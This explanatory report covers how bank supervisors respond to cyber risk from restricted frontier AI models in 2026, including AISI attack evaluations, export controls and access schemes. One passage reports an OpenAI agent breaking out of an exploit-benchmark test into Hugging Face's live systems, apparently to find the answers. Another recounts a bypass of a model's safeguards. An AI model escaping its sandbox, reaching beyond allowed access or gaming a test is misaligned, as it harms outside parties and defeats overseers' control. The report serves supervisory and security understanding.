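# How financial supervisors respond to cyber risks from AI models they cannot access

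## What do financial supervisors do, and what does it mean that they cannot access a model?

Financial supervisors are public authorities that check whether individual banks, insurers and pension funds operate safely, and that can order them to fix weaknesses. They also check whether a firm could cope with a cyberattack. This became harder in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model much better than earlier ones at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release to the public and let only selected organisations use it, for defensive work (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, *When machines attack*, Bank for International Settlements, 2026). Most of the world's banks, and most of the authorities that supervise them, did not get access.

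### Supervising a firm, writing its rules, watching the system

Regulation sets the rules a bank must follow. Supervisors check whether the bank follows them and whether it manages risks the rules don't cover. The Federal Reserve, in *About Bank Supervision*, compares supervisors to referees, who watch the match and give warnings but do not play. But bank examiners do more than referees. They also study how a bank works, what could go wrong there, and whether it has the money and managers to deal with it.

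In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises more than 100 large banks, which hold around 85% of banking assets. Each has its own supervisory team of ECB and national staff, and specialists also carry out inspections, according to the ECB's *Frequently asked questions*. National authorities supervise the roughly 2,000 smaller banks.

A single authority, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), supervises Australia's banks, insurers and most of its pension funds. APRA (2020) wants deposits to be safe, insurers to have the funds to pay claims, and pension trustees to manage people's money well. It does not promise that every firm will survive, because a firm that could never fail could hardly lend or invest. APRA also writes many of the standards it enforces, but its *What we do* lists writing and enforcing standards as separate functions with separate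 tools. When a firm falls short, APRA usually begins by asking for extra reporting or visiting the firm. It can then order the firm to act, restrict its business, ban individuals from the industry or go to court.

A supervisory expectation falls between a binding rule and advice. It is a supervisor's statement of how it will judge compliance with existing rules. In the ECB interview *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026), Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, described the ECB's expectations as non-binding, but acknowledged the banks' complaint that such guidance sometimes works like law in practice. The distinction matters here because, as Crisanto and colleagues found, financial authorities have mostly responded to frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time) by restating and sharpening existing requirements,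 and have written few new ones.

Other officials watch the financial system as a whole. Their work is usually called macroprudential policy, which the ECB's *A quick guide to macroprudential policies* (2017) contrasts with microprudential policy, which deals with individual institutions. If forty banks each keep their software in good order but all rent computers from the same cloud company, an official who examines them one at a time will see forty well-run banks and miss that one failure at the cloud company could stop them all at once. Something similar happened in July 2024, when a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike caused IT outages around the world. The Bank of England cites this among several incidents in *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*.

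Cyber risk from AI falls to both groups. In their International Monetary Fund note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry less about new types of attack than about scale, because many firms use the same technology and one flaw can expose them all. A supervisor who examines banks one at a time can miss this shared exposure.

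### Operational resilience, from the point of view of a card payment

Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep its important services running, or to restore them quickly, when systems fail or someone attacks them. Even a firm with plenty of money can lack it. Elderson (2026) gave the example of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the largest bank in the world by assets, in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*. In 2023 criminals hit its New York operation with ransomware, and the bank had trouble settling trades in US government bonds and reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick.

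British rules turn the idea into a series of tasks, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the country's two main financial supervisors, sets out for firms. A bank whose customers pay by card, for example, starts by naming the service as a customer would, such as "paying by card in a shop" rather than "the authorisation server". Then it maps what the service depends on, including the program that approves payments, the ledger of account balances, the fraud checks, the card network, a cloud provider, telephone lines, electricity and the people who know how to restart it all.

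Next the bank sets an impact tolerance, say four hours, which is the longest disruption it can allow before customers or markets suffer intolerable harm. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, payments are the only service for which the central bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches the whole financial system, sets its own expectation about the speed of recovery.

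The bank then tests itself against a severe but plausible scenario, such as losing its cloud provider on the last Saturday before Christmas. If the backup site would need six hours to take over, which exceeds the four-hour limit, the bank has to pay for a faster backup or arrange for the card network to approve small purchases on its behalf in the meantime. After a real incident, the bank restores the service and works out what it should have done differently. British firms had until 31 March 2025 to complete their mapping and testing, and the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reviews how they have kept it up since.

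Most of this works even if nobody knows who or what will cause the next outage. The four hours are the same for a flood, a bad update or an attack planned by an AI model, so a supervisor who cannot examine the model has good reason to rely on the method. Its weakness is the choice of test, which requires deciding how many systems the bank should assume it will lose at once, and how quickly. For a cyberattack, that decision depends on what attackers can do, and therefore on what the model can do.

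### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a small software company sells banks a program that prepares card-payment messages. Nine years ago, a programmer there left out a check on one kind of incoming message. The omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. It is also a zero-day, because the company does not know about it.

On 2 March a security researcher finds the flaw and tells the company privately. An attacker who knows about the flaw still needs an exploit, a working method of using it to cause harm, and writing one has traditionally taken skill and time. The company writes a patch, a software change that adds the missing check, and sends it to its customers on 10 March. The bank could not have repaired the program itself, which is a small example of third-party risk, the risk a firm takes on by depending on outside suppliers.

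The bank does not install the patch straight away either, because a faulty patch could itself stop card payments. Staff first test it on a copy of the system, then install it on a quiet Sunday night, 22 March. The bank must fix the vulnerability within the remediation window, which is the time between the vulnerability's discovery and its likely exploitation. If attackers need until April to build an exploit, the bank will have finished with more than a week to spare.

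But the patch also reveals where the hole was, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed. Elderson told the ECB's newsletter that Mythos could work backwards from a patch to an attack in hours, where this used to take weeks. In the example, the window would then close on about 11 March, and the bank would be exposed for eleven days even though it followed its own procedures exactly.

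Those procedures may also have misjudged the flaw's severity. Banks rank vulnerabilities by severity and fix the minor ones more slowly. Elderson was also concerned that Mythos could quickly combine several seemingly minor flaws into a serious attack. If it can, ranking each flaw separately will understate the severity of some. But patching everything at once means less testing and more interruptions. Crisanto and colleagues note that the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, accepts this trade-off and argues for more tolerance of planned downtime.

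### A weapon, a supplier and a defence

Banks, as well as attackers, might use the model. A bank may depend on it because one of the bank's services is built on it, or may want it as a defence, to find the holes in its own systems before anyone else does.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, separates AI as a threat from AI as a dependency and concentrates on dependency, which he considers the less developed part of current practice. The gap in his title is between trustworthiness and operational resilience. Most rules and standards for AI deal with trustworthiness, meaning whether a system is accurate, fair, well documented and properly overseen. Operational resilience is the ability to keep a service running when the system fails. A bank can do well on trustworthiness and badly on resilience. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitor its transactions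 with a machine-learning model. If it has also scrapped the old rules, it has nothing to fall back on, however good the model is. A customer-service chatbot is less of a worry as long as the bank keeps enough call-centre staff to take over.

Shelby adds that AI systems can fail without stopping. A model whose accuracy slips still answers on time, so a tolerance measured in hours of outage is never breached. In the card example, a fraud check could begin to turn away honest customers while every indicator looks normal. His cases are stylised and do not show how many firms are in this position, but they do establish that a supervisor could review a bank's AI governance thoroughly and miss the problem.

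A bank without access to an AI model mainly loses a way to find and fix its own weaknesses. In May 2026, large American banks with early access to Mythos were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that the model had flagged, according to Reuters' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Their euro area competitors had to look for such weaknesses with other tools. Lack of access doesn't make a bank safer from attack, since only the attacker needs the model, but it does spare the bank the risk of becoming dependent on it.

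A bank that gains access to one company's model and reorganises its security work around it becomes dependent on that company, and perhaps on a foreign government. Crisanto and colleagues record that in June 2026 a US export directive led Anthropic to cut foreign users off from two newer models for almost three weeks. Sovereign access risk is the danger that a decision by a foreign government or developer will cut firms off from a technology they depend on.

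### Who lacks access to what

When people say that financial authorities "lack access" to a model, they may mean that supervisors cannot test it, that the firms they supervise cannot use it, or that no financial authority can compel the developer to explain it or hand it over.

All of these seemed to be true in the euro area in May 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said the central bank was at a disadvantage because it lacked access to Mythos. Elderson said that euro area banks did not have it either. Anthropic, the developer, gave information only voluntarily. It had agreed to give high-level briefings to the European Commission and to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, according to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*.

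A firm's access to a model does not give its supervisor access. For example, an insurer might be admitted to a restricted release, in which the developer offers the model only to organisations it has selected or vetted. The insurer could then use the model to search its own software, but its supervisor would have to ask what the search found. The supervisor is at least entitled to ask, because it has authority over the insurer.

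A supervisor may also learn a good deal about a model that none of its banks has used, if it can draw on a government institute that has evaluated the model. The UK AI Security Institute, which is not a financial supervisor, published its own evaluation of Mythos Preview on 13 April, six days after the announcement.

A supervisor that can use a model may still have no power to compel its developer. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public in April 2026, so a bank and its supervisor could both try it, but an account gave neither of them a right to see OpenAI's internal test results or to hear in advance about the next model. A supervisor can test an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone with enough computing power can run, as much as it likes and still have no power over a developer on another continent. Financial law mainly applies to firms that hold a licence. In some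 places it also covers critical third parties, suppliers on which so many financial firms depend that the law lets authorities oversee them directly.

These problems have different remedies. A government institute can partly make up for a supervisor's inability to test a model. Banks without the model can use weaker tools, and Elderson suggested that they watch how the priorities of banks with access were shifting. Getting answers from a developer that declines to give them is a matter for legislation or diplomacy.

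Much supervisory work needs no access to a model. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks as AI threats loom* (Walker, November 2026) reports that the ECB's latest bank-by-bank review exposed deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. An examiner can spot an unpatched server or an untested backup without running Mythos, but will find it harder to tell from a bank's own records how long the bank has to fix them.

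## How much do the strongest AI models raise cyber risk in finance?

Financial authorities have mostly judged these models from tests run by others. In July 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, both published papers on the cyber risk from these models. Both papers drew on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) measurements of how well a model attacks a test network. Estimating the risk to a bank from those measurements takes several more steps, and the evidence for them is weaker.

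### What the tests measured

In AISI's simplest tests, a model has to find a weakness that staff have planted in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. There are 95 of these tasks, at four levels of difficulty. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on the expert tasks 68.6% of the time, more than any model before it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out weeks later, scored 71.4%.

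To track progress, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

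The doubling-time estimate is rough because AISI timed human experts on somewhat more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or longer. Still, leaving out any one model keeps the figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR, a research non-profit, gets 4.2 months for software engineering. Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

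A real intrusion takes many steps, and an attacker who gets stuck at one may achieve nothing, so AISI also built simulated networks, called cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a small company's network and must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. A human expert would need about 14 to 20 hours to do this. Models from late 2025 got about a third of the way on average. Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on a simulated power plant, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

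Nobody was defending these networks. Crisanto and colleagues point out that they had no realistic system for detecting intruders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and fewer machines, users and files than a real company. The model also started with access to the network. The results are therefore better evidence of how far an intruder could get after breaking into a bank than of how likely a break-in is.

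ExploitGym, a benchmark built from 898 real vulnerabilities, tests whether a model can produce a working exploit when given evidence that a particular flaw exists. This is roughly an attacker's position after a vendor has published a patch. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 of the flaws, GPT-5.5 with 120, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, with 15. Mythos Preview failed on more than four-fifths of the flaws, but a bank usually has more than one flaw waiting for a patch. If it had thirty like those in the benchmark, the model could exploit about five.

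An accident in July 2026 gave some evidence that such abilities carry over to real systems. OpenAI was running an internal test based on ExploitGym, with safeguards off and plenty of computing power. The AI agent broke out of the test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers instead of solving the tasks. Hugging Face reported limited access to internal data and credentials. Crisanto and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because OpenAI had removed restrictions that its customers face.

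By the end of the year AISI had a much harder network, "Zero Energy", which it had spent five months on. It has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives its median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

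"Zero Energy" addresses the objection that AISI had left a weak path for the models to find in earlier tests, but other objections remain. The network was still smaller than a typical company's, no security team was on duty, and a configuration error gave the models access to more of the internal system than AISI had intended, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI also switched off the safeguards that apply to public users.

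The absence of defenders matters a lot, because a bank that notices an intruder early can lock the intruder out. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the model scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. So models got better at breaking into systems very quickly in 2026, but there is less evidence that they got better at avoiding detection.

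### How one flaw could affect many banks

The company in the earlier example sells its payment-message program to many banks. When it publishes the patch, all those banks have the same flaw and perhaps only hours to fix it. Adrian and colleagues worry about this shared exposure.

Researchers who find a serious software flaw often give the vendor up to 90 days to fix it before they publish. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the ESRB expects the strongest models to leave banks less time to respond than they used to have, by cutting the period between a flaw's first use in an attack and its widespread use from weeks to hours.

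The number of flaws makes this worse, because fixing the worst ones first works only while serious flaws are fairly rare. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software, and that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. These are the developer's own figures, but even a fraction of that number would overwhelm a small bank's security team. Small firms also suffer more because many security costs, such as software and specialist staff, do not shrink with the size of the firm.

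A flaw at a cloud company, or in free software that thousands of programs contain, can affect banks that have never heard of the company or the software. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to list their technology suppliers. But the ESRB warns that the lists may miss suppliers further down the chain, and some firms are exempt. An official could therefore know that a program is dangerous but not how many banks rely on it. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gives an idea of the possible damage, with estimated losses of more than $5 billion at America's 500 largest companies alone.

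Damage from a cyberattack spreads furthest through the systems that clear and settle payments and trades. A customer whose bank card fails may have another card, but banks that settle their payments through one central system have few substitutes if it stops. A bank that doesn't receive the money it expected may then be unable to make its own payments.

People can also move their money out of fear. In the mildest of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios, criminal groups obtain strong AI models and attack the firms that are easiest to rob, mainly small banks, investment firms and companies that hold cryptocurrency. Several crypto companies suffer large losses, and some go bankrupt as a result. Most of the banks suffer minor losses, and only one fails and goes into resolution, the official procedure for winding up or restructuring a failing bank. At this point the attacks are still separate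 and local.

But customers of other small banks now wonder whether theirs will be next, and move their deposits to larger banks. Rating agencies downgrade small banks as a group because of the increased cyber risk. Borrowing becomes more expensive for them, and still more money leaves, including from banks that no one has attacked.

The ESRB does not estimate how likely this scenario is, and much depends on how many customers would move their savings after an attack on another bank.

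### What an attack costs, and who pays for defence

Aldasoro and colleagues approach the question as economists, asking how the models change costs and incentives for attackers and defenders. They argue that attacks suit AI models unusually well because they proceed in stages, and each stage produces an error message or another sign of success or failure. The model can learn from this feedback and try again.

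A complete attack uses an estimated 100 million tokens, the small units of text by which developers charge. That would cost some $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with GPT-5.5 and several other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models, such as DeepSeek.

These prices are per attempt, successful or not. If Mythos Preview succeeds six times in ten, as it did in "The Last Ones", each success costs roughly $8,000 to $17,000. The $50 figure by itself should not worry a bank much, because a cheap model that always gets stuck halfway achieves nothing. The "Zero Energy" result is more worrying because GPT-6.2 Astra solved a harder network every time, for a median of $168, less than five months after the bulletin came out. That figure does not include the effort a criminal would need to get past the public version's safeguards.

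Defenders can use the same models, and their costs fall too, but the bulletin argues that the two sides do not gain equally because a bank has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. The balance could therefore shift towards the attacker even if both adopt AI at the same speed. Lower costs also change who attacks, because they make more difference to criminals who could not afford experts than to hostile states that already could.

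When many firms share the same software, each may also have too little reason to pay for finding flaws in it. Suppose that forty banks use the payment-message program, that a thorough search for flaws costs €200,000, and that finding the flaw would save each bank €50,000. The banks would save €2 million in total, but none would pay for the search alone, because it would cost four times what that bank saved. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that firms may invest too little in finding and disclosing flaws, and that authorities therefore have a reason to organise joint searches and share the results. This argument holds even if the models are less dangerous than AISI's tests suggest.

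Defenders appear to be using the models already. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Across all software, newly published critical flaws rose from about ten a day in 2022–25 to almost twenty after 1 April 2026, though Aldasoro and colleagues caution that such counts also grow with the software industry and with the number of people looking for flaws. Firms benefit from the fixes only if they install them.

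The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit more in the long run. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, also thinks that attackers will gain more at first. In a post covered by Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, he argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker may not care if its AI agent crashes a bank's computer, but a bank that lets its own agent shut down suspicious machines could stop its card payments.

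### The case for less alarm

A good deal of evidence supports doubts about how much the strongest models raise cyber risk. Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and weak passwords and old, unpatched software still cause most security problems. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1, two commercial AI products much less capable than Mythos Preview, to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal data relating to as many as 195 million people. Crisanto and colleagues note that ordinary measures such as patching and changing passwords could have addressed many of the weaknesses.

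The reply is that ordinary weaknesses are very common, and AI makes them easier to find and use. Verizon, an American telecoms company, found in the 2026 edition of its annual study of data breaches that attackers most often got in by exploiting vulnerabilities, the route used in 31% of breaches. Stolen or misused credentials, previously the leading route, had dropped to 13%. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on a US government list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, so they were falling behind before Mythos existed. These figures don't show how much the new models have added to the risk, but they do show that a faster attacker would find many unfixed vulnerabilities.

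The other complaint is that AI developers gain from alarm. A company that calls its product too dangerous to release also advertises its power. Critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to attract attention. By one count that Crisanto and colleagues cite, Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and OpenAI used it 30 times. Security companies also have an interest in alarm, and some of the most dramatic figures come from them. CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks in 2025.

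A word count is weak evidence of motive, and a company can profit from a true warning. It is more useful to look at evidence other than what developers and vendors say about themselves. AISI, a government body with nothing to sell, found similar abilities in the models of two rival companies, one of which had made its model available to everyone. Claims that outsiders cannot check, such as the number of flaws Mythos Preview has found, deserve more skepticism.

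### Attacks on financial firms so far

For most of 2026, real attacks gave less evidence of the risk than tests did. On 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

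South Korea probably had the first AI-run attacks on banks. At least seven financial institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank, suffered breaches that came to light on 30 September. The breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, including names, incomes and borrowing histories. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls them the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The officials suspected that a Chinese security tool called Artex AI was used. President Lee Jae Myung said more cautiously that there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks.

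The attackers who hit Korean banks do not seem to have needed a model like Mythos. According to Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, they got in through websites for loan agents, and the apparent failures were ordinary lapses of the kind that American regulators also keep finding.

India's cyber agency, CERT-In, warned in November that AI-assisted attacks were abusing trusted business procedures and triggering unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). The consequences in India therefore went beyond stolen data, making it the clearer case of interference with payments, but neither country has reported anything like the system-wide disruption in the ESRB's worst scenario.

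On 24 November the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the incidents, and none relied on newly discovered flaws. The rise is therefore compatible with the NCSC's statement three weeks earlier. The attackers mostly combined freely available hacking software with either cheap open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months, or illegally resold access to commercial models.

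A supervisor without access to Mythos could thus have found most of the weaknesses that attackers used in 2026. This may not remain true. After the "Zero Energy" results, the NCSC told all organisations, including those outside finance, that the models' progress had changed their risks (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). Attackers' AI tools are now noisy and fairly easy to detect, but the NCSC expects this may change if their makers start to design for stealth.

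## Who decides when these models are released, and how do those decisions affect supervision?

For most of 2026, developers decided who could use their strongest models and when, except for almost three weeks in June, when the US government decided. Bank supervisors took no visible part in either case, although banks they supervise gained or lost access to a model as a result. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the US agencies the company worked with that spring, including the Treasury and the Commerce Department, but does not mention a bank supervisor.

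### Which financial firms had access, from April to June

On 7 April Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, mostly large technology and security companies, and JPMorganChase is the only bank among them. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software but did not name them, so a supervisor who wanted to know whether a bank's software suppliers were in the group had to ask the suppliers. Several large American banks had the model by May.

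Anthropic held the model back because the skill that helps a defender find a flaw also helps an attacker, and the company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block attackers without blocking defenders. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. A restricted release would give defenders a head start. The decision also had a political side, since Anthropic wrote in April that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI.

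In February, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that checks users' identities and relaxes some safeguards for security professionals. It released GPT-5.5 to everyone on 23 April. On 7 May, it extended the scheme to that model and offered a variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The variant refuses fewer security tasks, but Crisanto and colleagues note that OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable. OpenAI also planned to offer the variant to European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities.

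The euro area's lack of access in May now looks less complete than it did at the time, because any bank in Frankfurt or Madrid could buy GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks. However, banks could not easily get a version that would do security work without refusing.

On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Crisanto and colleagues list some organisations that the Financial Times named as having access, including the New York Stock Exchange, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The countries they list include seven of the EU's 27 members. None of the listed organisations is a central bank or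 a financial supervisor.

Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a regional savings bank would affect far fewer, but an attack on its software supplier might affect that many. So for a small bank, its supplier's access to the model probably mattered more than its own.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a newer model with strong safeguards, to the general public. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Any bank or supervisor could use Fable 5, but only for three days.

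### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it, with immediate effect, to obtain a government licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy that Bloomberg saw, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

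The US government's letter applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). US banks therefore lost access too. Sources disagree on who was cut off because they confuse the order with its effect. Crisanto and colleagues write that Anthropic disabled the models for non-US users, while the ESRB describes access in one place as restricted to US nationals and in another as suspended for all customers.

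Even perfect identity checks would not have helped the bank in Frankfurt. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, foreign nationals under the export rules include companies not incorporated in the United States and people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents. An American bank would also have had to keep the models away from most of its London staff.

The order did not cover Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said access to all its other models would continue. The ESRB's description of Project Glasswing as effectively halted therefore seems too strong.

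The letter gave no specific reason for the restriction. It cited two legal powers, one over emerging technology essential to national security and one over items that might reach a foreign military's intelligence services. A report by Amazon researchers triggered the restriction. They had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously to the concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

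Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous. It tested weaker models on the same flaws, and several, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found them. Every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic was evaluating its own product while that product was off the market, but its tests are specific enough for others to repeat.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order in more general terms, telling a congressional committee in July that it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The order implied that the safeguards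 were inadequate, so if Anthropic is right, the government's own testers disagreed.

The order's legality is also in doubt. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, calls it unprecedented to treat remote use of an AI model as an export. The export control bureau said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet without receiving its code is not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay makes a similar point about Fable 5, whose users receive answers to their questions without seeing the model's parameters. However, someone who asks enough questions can train a rival model on the answers, so access may give away more of the technology than the older opinions assumed. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

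For a bank supervisor, the procedure matters more than the outcome of the lawsuit. When the US government changes a general rule, it often publishes a draft first, which gives foreign banks time to prepare. In this case it sent a private letter to one company. Kessler said that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked what standards the department had used and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. A supervisor in Sydney or Frankfurt could hardly have predicted the order if even members of Congress did not know the standards behind it.

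### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed an approved list of about 100 organisations, all American, to use Mythos 5 again. Crisanto and colleagues say the list included banks. Every foreign bank still needed a licence, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government. It limited the release at the government's request and called the limit a short-term step. For a few days, both companies' newest models were available only to organisations that the government knew about.

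The government withdrew its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations and was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and the Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licences, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

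Fable 5 also returned with an additional filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The technique had mostly involved asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws, which a bank's security team would also want to do. A bank that had tested its tools on Fable 5 in the second week of June would have had to test them again in July.

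By the autumn, Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's approach. On 6 October it launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program, and security teams can apply for one of its three levels of access. The programme covers Mythos 5.1 and later models, and existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access level. A bank can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who gets access.

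OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest network in every attempt, also has a public version with safeguards. So by the end of the year, the main question had shifted from whether a bank could use a strong model to how many safeguards the developer would remove for that bank. This is harder for supervisors to track, because two banks may report using the same model when one of them has a version that refuses half of its security requests.

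### Release dates and supervisory deadlines

Supervisors usually give banks months to respond to a letter, because banks have to find staff and money and get decisions from their boards. The ECB wrote to banks' chief executives about protecting their systems and set a deadline of 31 October, 207 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

AISI estimated in February that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double about 1.45 times in 6.8 months, making it roughly 2.7 times as long. If the best model could reliably complete a four-hour task in April, the best model on 31 October could complete a task of almost eleven hours.

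| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April | Task length compared with April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Project Glasswing expands to more than 15 countries | 56 | 1.3 times |
| 7 July | ESRB publishes its report | 91 | 1.6 times |
| 31 October | ECB deadline | 207 | 2.7 times |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | 211 | 2.8 times |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its "Zero Energy" results | 238 | 3.2 times |

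The figures in the right-hand column are projections of the trend. With AISI's earlier doubling time of eight months, the figure for 31 October would be 1.8 times. If Mythos Preview was the start of a faster trend, it would be more than 2.7 times. A model that can handle tasks 2.7 times as long does not make a break-in at a bank 2.7 times as likely, for the same reasons that apply to AISI's tests in general.

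A deadline can be reasonable for a bank but slow compared with the pace of model releases. Between 7 April and 31 October, Anthropic and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Fable 5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5.1, among others. A bank that spent the summer preparing for what Mythos Preview could do was preparing for a model that its developer had already replaced. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only 50 days after GPT-5.5-Cyber.

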